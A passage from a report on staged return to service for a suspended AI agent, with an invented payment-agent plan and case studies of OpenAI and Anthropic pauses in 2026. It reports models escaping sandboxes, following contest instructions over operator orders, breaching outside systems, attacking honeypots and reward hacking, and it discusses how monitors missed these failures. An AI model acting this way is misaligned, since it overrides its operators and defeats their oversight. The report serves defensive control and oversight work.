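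1. A tester outside the approval team writes false proposals, such as a duplicate invoice, a wrong amount or an account number with two digits swapped.
2. The tester puts them in the approval queue and keeps them out of the live knowledge store.
3. The payment software recognises each test case and blocks it even if a reviewer approves it.
4. The tester records how many the reviewers caught, by type of case and time of day.

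With eight test cases a day, reviewers would see 64 in an eight-day stage. If they missed three, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would be about 12%. That bound applies only to the kinds of cases the tester thought of, and obvious fakes make reviewers look better than they are. If reviewers miss too many, the first thing to change is probably the screen or the number of payments each person must approve.

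The agent's failures and the reviewers' misses are not independent, because a letter convincing enough to fool the agent may fool a clerk as well. The agent proposed a false account in 3 of 40 attack variants, with an upper bound of about 18%. Multiplying that bound by the reviewers' 12% miss rate gives roughly 2%, which could understate the risk of a false account getting past both.

### The invented company's schedule

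The schedule counts working days from the start of stage 1, and all the figures are invented.

| Stage | Working days | What the company needs before it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | 1–5 | Thresholds met after a restart, a nightly import and a restore from backup |
| Shadow run | 6–13 | 3,200 invoices, with every difference from staff payments explained |
| Read-only answers | 14–18 | 300 checked answers with no serious fault |
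| Approved payments | 19–26 | 3,200 proposals with no serious fault, and at least 61 of 64 test cases caught |
| Automatic payments under 500 euros | 27–36 | 3,000 payments with no serious fault |
| Five more sources | 37–61 | For each source, at least 299 payments that used it, with no serious fault |
| Memory writes | 62–82 | A full month of invoices and stable results on the fixed tests |
| Full operation | From 83 | Nothing further, though the payment limit rises in steps |

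The agent regains access to the five sources in order of how well the company can verify them. Current mailboxes come first, followed by the supplier portal, memories from before the theft, and then messages from the customer-service agent. The old shared mailbox comes last because nobody has traced its emails, although the finance director had agreed to keep it searchable. Staff can search it themselves until the agent regains access.

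Each source gets five days, enough for 299 payments if about 60 a day use it. The old mailbox may need longer. A clean run of 299 payments rules out only faults that affect more than about 1% of payments, a weaker result than the earlier stages provide. A person must therefore approve payments that use a new source until that source has passed.

Suppose that on day 43, just after the portal opens, a supplier's letter claims that a payment failed, and the agent proposes to pay again. The bank's records show that the payment went through, so the company closes the portal and examines everything else from that account. Automatic payments based on contracts and supplier records can continue because neither source was involved in the fault. When the portal reopens, its count restarts from zero.

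The tool that changes bank details stays off until staff have traced or deleted the old emails. Even then, every change requires a phone call to the supplier first. The agent can return to full operation without regaining every power it once had. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends never letting an agent take destructive actions, such as deletions, in a live system.

At 20,000 euros a day, the 18 days before the agent proposes its first real payment cost 360,000 euros, while a repeat of the theft would cost 500,000. The first three stages can overlap because none of them lets the agent move money. If the shadow run began on day 1 and read-only answers on day 6, both would be finished by day 10, saving 160,000 euros. Extending the later stages costs less because the agent is already doing useful work.

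### How staging fails

A stage should end when the agent meets the exit condition. The dates in the plan only forecast when that will happen, but a plan with dates can end up moving forward by date alone. If a holiday period brings only 150 payments a day, an eight-day stage covers 1,200 payments, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 payments has about a 30% chance of not appearing in that time.

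Staff may also lift caps without telling anyone. A manager might raise the payment limit to clear a month-end backlog, and nobody lowers it again. The closest evidence comes from people who use agents on their own files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 80 of those the agent's actions went through without any approval prompt. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

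Changing a cap should require two people, and a temporary increase should expire automatically. Comparing the live settings with the approved ones every day would catch most of the unapproved settings that these rules miss.

Stop conditions fail when they go off too often. Google warns that operators may ignore or disable a canary process that raises false alarms. At 400 payments a day, a rule that wrongly stops the agent on one payment in 1,000 would stop it about every two and a half days, and by the second week someone would be restarting it without checking why it stopped. Only rare and serious events should stop the agent automatically, such as a payment to an unconfirmed account or repeated blocked payments to the same supplier. Lesser warnings can go to a person.

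The person who restarts the agent after a stop should not be someone with a backlog to clear, and they should write down what caused the stop. If the same stop condition has triggered three times and the cause was recorded as "false alarm" each time, someone outside the team should read the logs before the agent makes another payment.

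## How organisations have returned suspended AI systems to service

Real organisations rarely describe how they brought an AI system back in as much detail as the invented company's plan, which has eight stages and a written condition for leaving each one. Few public accounts concern poisoned retrieval, and none of the cases below began with a poisoned knowledge store. The cases are useful because in each one OpenAI or Anthropic stopped something, later restarted some or all of it, and explained why.

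For each case, this section covers what the company suspended, what it found, what evidence it published, what it restored and in what order, who decided, and what happened next. The six claims in the evidence set are a good standard for comparison, though neither company wrote with them in mind.

Most of the suspended work was research. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so its research settings differ from its customers' settings. Pausing a training run also doesn't delay payments to suppliers, although delay is expensive for companies competing to release the best model.

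### A long-running model returns to limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access because the model had taken unauthorised actions.

In one task, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions and got out of its sandbox to do so.

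Of these cases, this one comes closest to poisoned retrieval, because the model read the contest's instructions during its work and followed them instead of an order from the people it worked for. Nobody had planted those instructions, but an instruction embedded in a supplier letter works the same way.

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cited it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the entry while another company was testing the model on the same contest. OpenAI could not have recalled these copies of the result, though in this case they were harmless.

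OpenAI concluded that its existing evaluations had missed these failures because they were meant for models that work on shorter tasks. Its safeguards also judged one action at a time, so they had the same blind spot as a clerk who approves single tool calls. The company made four changes before the model came back:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
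- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. On that basis, it restored limited internal access.

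This was the equivalent of the invented company running a replay on its old store with the new safeguards on, so it tested the safeguards more than the model. OpenAI warns that the model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replay, because its outputs vary and the reconstruction was imperfect. A replay without incident could therefore mean that the safeguards had nothing to catch. OpenAI does not say how many replays it ran, what share of bad actions the safeguards caught or what the pass mark was, so an outsider cannot tell how strong the result is.

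The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to shut down on its machine, which did no harm because it timed out. A payment agent that ordered a transfer to a thief would also do no harm if the bank's website were down, but the fault would still be serious. It is safer to rate a missed action by what it would have done if it had succeeded.

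By 20 July 2026, several weeks after the return, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt users less often. Starting cautiously is reasonable because a safeguard that is too loose may do much more harm than the delays caused by one that is too strict. However, OpenAI would need to repeat the replays after each change that makes the monitor more lenient.

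### OpenAI's return after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

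OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two suspensions. Immediately after the breach, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives a higher score for better results.

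The breach was only one of the reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The conditions for resuming therefore had to address both the breach and what the next model might do.

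Work came back in roughly this order:

1. OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to run code.
2. It reviewed research workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.
3. It continued RL training at a smaller scale under stricter controls.
4. It restarted its large RL run on 28 August.

On 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, so size alone did not determine the order of return. OpenAI had been moving workloads into more secure environments, starting with research on safety and alignment. This makes sense because that research helps produce the evidence for everything else. The invented company would similarly want its test copy running before its payment tool.

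OpenAI did not return one model to service. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the breach, and had restricted researchers' access to it. The company had never intended to release the prototype. Permanent retirement is also worth considering after poisoning, particularly for an agent that is easy to replace. Keeping an encrypted copy preserves the evidence and makes it hard for anyone to switch the agent back on by mistake.

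### What OpenAI published before and after the restart

According to the August post, OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of advanced models and on their RL training. The new controls extend it to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to programs that investigate it more thoroughly. This adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing that OpenAI monitors.

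OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because staff pause the activity when they are unsure. These time limits would be far too long for the accounts-payable agent, which makes about 50 payments an hour, so its software should hold a suspicious payment until it has been checked.

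OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a test that used honeypots, or bait targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, when an automatic reviewer rejected one of its actions, Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

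These results are encouraging, and a test based on the actual incident is more relevant than a general one. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tests Astra's honeypot result is based on. The 95% upper bound on Astra's rate would be about 5.8% with 50 independent tests and about 0.3% with 1,000. OpenAI also doesn't state a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept the model out of service.

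There is also a gap between the evidence and the decision, because the results are for Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, while the run it had restarted four days earlier was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI said it restarted that run because new safety and security requirements were in place for its training environment.

OpenAI also tested its earlier production safeguards against the breach and believes they would have prevented it. If so, the breach was possible because those safeguards were switched off in the system where it happened. The same could happen to a payment company that tests its agent without the software limits while the test copy is still connected to the bank.

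None of these posts names the person or committee that approved a restart. The US government had no publicly visible formal role in the decision. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The model may not have been from the same run, but the failure came soon after weeks of work on this kind of containment.

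OpenAI again paused RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It based the decision to resume on a new round of testing and the resulting repairs.

For the tests, OpenAI told teams of agents running on its most cyber-capable models to look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

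After the July breach, OpenAI reduced the links between its training systems and the internet but chose to leave some open for measurement, logging and authentication. The testing agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard. A company with a poisoned knowledge store could make a similar mistake by closing the supplier portal but forgetting a synchronisation service or shared calendar, because its staff don't think of those as sources of documents.

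In the statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI summed up the tests by saying that agents had no way out that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This is weaker than saying that agents had no way out, because it allows for a route that is difficult to use and for an easy one that the monitors would notice. A layered defence can reasonably accept either. The claim also depends on the monitors working every time.

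OpenAI restored only part of the models' earlier access. It replaced live internet access in frontier training with what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages in which models can practise searching and browsing. According to the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), intensive testing of this kind is now part of the safety cases OpenAI uses to decide whether training can proceed. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

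The offline world is similar to the read-only stage in the invented company's plan, in that it keeps the useful activity and removes the dangerous connection. A stored page can still contain false facts or hostile instructions, so staff using a copy for retrieval need to check its content as well as its isolation. Stored pages stay the same until somebody updates them, so staff have a fixed set of content to check.

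OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would look like. A restriction with no published exit condition is easy to lift too early, because nobody has to show that anything in particular has changed.

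OpenAI proposed guidelines for safer RL training two days before training resumed. They include records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, a live monitor that can automatically pause a run, and attack tests on every service a model could reach. They also include thresholds for stopping a run if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives no figures for those thresholds, and quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". The October decision therefore did not go through a finished approval system.

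OpenAI published its account on 23 October, 22 days after resuming training, so outsiders could not have used it to object beforehand. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

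By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It found these incidents in a review under way since July, so it was still searching for past harm after two returns to service. That may be unavoidable for a company with so many agents. If the payment company did the same, it would return its agent to service before anyone knew how many suppliers had lost money, which is much harder to defend with only 35 payments on the list.

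In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for different stages of a model's life: containment in sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This sequence is for new models, but a suspended agent can go through a similar one.

### Anthropic rolls back and recertifies

Anthropic dealt with contaminated training months before its agents caused trouble outside the company. Its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February staff noticed a model in training addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also earning rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly.

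Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before it learned the behaviour. It also changed the RL environments (practice tasks and their scoring rules) in which the model had learned it. This resembles rolling back to a known-good snapshot and then working on how the poisoned content got in. Anthropic could do this because it had saved a suitable version and could tell roughly when the problem began.

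By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and vulnerability to reward hacking. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

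Of all the cases, this is the best model for a knowledge store. Anthropic checked individual items, removed the bad ones, and kept each out until somebody had repaired and approved it. It could do this because its environments have owners who can fix them. The invented company could ask its accounts team to do the same for supplier letters, but nobody owns most of the emails in its old shared mailbox.

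The weak point was the human reviewers, who sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so a flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A company that checks flagged documents could also have a second person review a sample of the dismissals, since the logs can look orderly even when a dismissal was wrong.

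### Anthropic's partial return in August

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run by outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. In all four incidents, the models were deliberately running with reduced safeguards.

Anthropic paused outside organisations' security tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic's review showed that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It also found that models had taken advantage of badly configured sandboxes,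 though this had not compromised any outside system.

By 31 August, different parts of the work had reached different points:

| Work | Status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal security tests | Resumed | A real-time classifier that blocks suspicious actions, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| External security tests | Resumed | Partners follow a set of practices, including checks on the sandbox before each evaluation |
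| Most RL training | Resumed | A similar classifier in the higher-risk environments |
| Some high-risk RL environments | Paused | Manual review |
| Other high-risk RL environments | Paused | An updated classifier |

This is a good example of returning work in parts, and Anthropic was open about what remained off. But most of the conditions are tasks to finish, and an exit condition should also require a result. "Until someone has reviewed it" does not specify what the reviewer must find, and an updated classifier may be no better at catching the relevant behaviour. The payment company would be doing the same if it reopened a mailbox as soon as it installed a new filter, without first testing the filter with false letters.

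Anthropic resumed most of this work before it had finished investigating. Its preliminary view was that the models had reasoned their way into treating real systems as simulated and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also thought the design of the tests had contributed. NIST recommends fixing root causes before production use, which would count against resuming before the investigation was finished.

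The case for resuming anyway is that some controls work whatever the cause. A classifier can block an escape attempt even if no one knows why the model made it. The finance director in the invented example applied the same reasoning by letting the agent pay only accounts already on file while 60,000 emails remained untraced. This reasoning holds as long as the control is reliable and covers the relevant harm. It is much weaker for mistakes that look like normal work.

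Anthropic tested one suspected cause by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that were vulnerable to cheating, then placing it in simulated versions of several incidents. The model tried to escape and attack simulated systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that such training can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that such training caused the July incidents. Anthropic claims only that the two were at least partly related.

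The most serious criticism, made in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, is that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter points out that the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

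Anthropic's account partly supports the criticism. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally checked the rest afterwards, using automated reviews of a sample of records. In a later assessment, it also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has added direct tests for the behaviour, including a badly configured security exercise that no model can solve by permitted means.

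An operator whose monitoring missed a failure for three months needs to show that its new monitoring would detect that failure, because three months without a detected failure don't prove that the problem is fixed. This is why the invented company planted a letter to set off its alert. Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review, which could be a more convincing test than its own account.

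### How the cases compare

OpenAI and Anthropic published much more about causes, containment and monitoring than about whether the restored systems still did their ordinary work well. Neither reported a timed emergency-stop drill like the one the invented company ran. Traceability to verified sources came up mainly in Anthropic's recertification of its training environments.

The companies themselves made every decision to resume, and their posts on the July and August returns name no individual approver. Anthropic set "strict exit criteria" for one group of returns, but the criteria applied to teams of its own staff, whom it had moved to security work in the spring, and it did not publish them.

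| Case in 2026 | What came back | What stayed off | Main evidence published | What happened next | Numeric threshold for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal access, with new monitoring | Wider access | Replays of earlier failures, without counts | No serious circumvention reported in the first several weeks | None published |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach | A safer way to run code, then reviewed workloads, smaller training runs and the large run | Some smaller runs, and the retired prototype | Description of controls; tests of Astra | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | None published; 30-minute targets apply to alerts and pauses |
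| OpenAI's September pause | RL training and internal use | Live internet access during training | Findings from attack tests, published 22 days after the restart | METR and Redwood reported separate flaws and had not verified the fixes | None reported |
| Anthropic's February rollback | Training from an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training | Description of the behaviour | Flawed environments outpaced reviewers by spring | None published |
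| Anthropic's April freeze | Flagged environments, after repair and new certification | Environments not yet repaired | Share of environments flagged | Some flawed environments still got through | None published |
| Anthropic's August pauses | Security tests and most RL training | Some high-risk RL environments | Review of test records; description of controls | A later assessment found that earlier audits had given no warning | None published |
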